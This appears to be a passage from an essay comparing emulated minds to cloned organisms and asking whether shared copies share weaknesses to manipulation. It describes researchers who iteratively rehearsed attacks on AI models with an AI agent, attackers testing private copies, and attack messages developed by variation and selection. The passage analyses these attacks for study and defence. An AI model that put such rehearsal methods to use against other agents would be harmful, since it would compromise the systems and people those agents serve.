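Common minds would be at greater risk even if thieves didn't prefer to target them. Suppose that each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a year. A mind with 1,000 copies has about a 0.1% chance of losing at least one, while a mind with a million copies has a 63% chance. If a thief can rehearse a manipulation on one stolen copy and then use it on all the others, each copy of the common mind faces a much higher risk. This calculation assumes that thefts are independent and that owners guard every copy equally well. A common mind whose copies were all kept in one secure place could be safer than a rare mind whose copies were scattered among careless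 owners.

People already rehearse attacks on AI models. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, researchers used an AI agent to test their attacks, work out why each attempt had failed and revise the instructions. After a similar amount of work, their attack on GPT-5.6 Luna was doing about as badly as the one they later abandoned on Grok 4.6. It succeeded only after thousands more jobs. The researchers could use the models without stealing anything. Attackers can also download some models and run them in private, where the company that made them can't see the attempts.

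### How far copies resemble clones

Copied minds would inherit weaknesses even more exactly than the cloned snails did. The evidence from AI models supports this only in part, since errors in copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68, not 1, and an attack that worked on some assistants failed on many others. An emulation would also react differently depending on its mood and what it had just been doing. Frequent resets would remove much of this variation, so an attacker who had rehearsed on a saved state would know fairly well what to expect.

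Experience would make copies diverge, and Hanson expects an em to be identical to its original only at the moment of copying. It is unclear whether this divergence would protect ems. Years in a different job might change how a person responds to flattery or threats, or might leave the relevant weakness untouched, as the pirate character did in the AI agents. Owners would also have a reason to prevent divergence, because a copy that has changed may no longer be loyal. Replacing copies every day would protect against gradual corruption but preserve any weakness the copies shared.

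Owners can repair copies in ways that have no equivalent for snails. A company can correct one AI model and replace every copy. The short warning in *Mind Viruses* is good evidence that one small change can protect many agents. For emulations, this claim rests only on argument, and it is harder to defend because a weakness of character may have no simple correction. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own experience, so restoring one would lose little. But backups help only after somebody notices the attack, and a manipulated guard may not report it.

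Unlike a population of snails, the copies could all be guarded carefully by a single operator, who could also see an attack on one copy and warn the rest within minutes. But relying on one operator concentrates the risk, because an intruder who took over the operator's systems could change every copy without persuading any of them. The operator could abuse the same power. Chomanski would rather have several institutions compete to protect emulations than one central authority, partly because a provider has less power over someone who can get what he needs from many other independent providers. His concern is the emulations' welfare, but the argument also applies to their security.

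Unlike parasites, attackers can plan, so they could switch to a newly common clan at once. They could also spend months on a unique mind, such as an emulated bank manager, if it guarded something valuable, so rarity would protect only minds that guarded nothing attackers wanted. Attackers who plan can also use evolution. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed their messages by variation and selection, and could run many generations without waiting for hosts to reproduce.

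In one respect, copied minds could fit the Red Queen better than operating systems do. Most of Hanson's ems last only for a short task, and employers create new ones all the time. If employers learned that a clan was easy to manipulate, they could stop copying it the next day, and its share would fall almost at once. Attackers would then have a reason to study whichever clan took over its jobs. An employer who had spent years training one mind might still prefer to keep it and add another guard.
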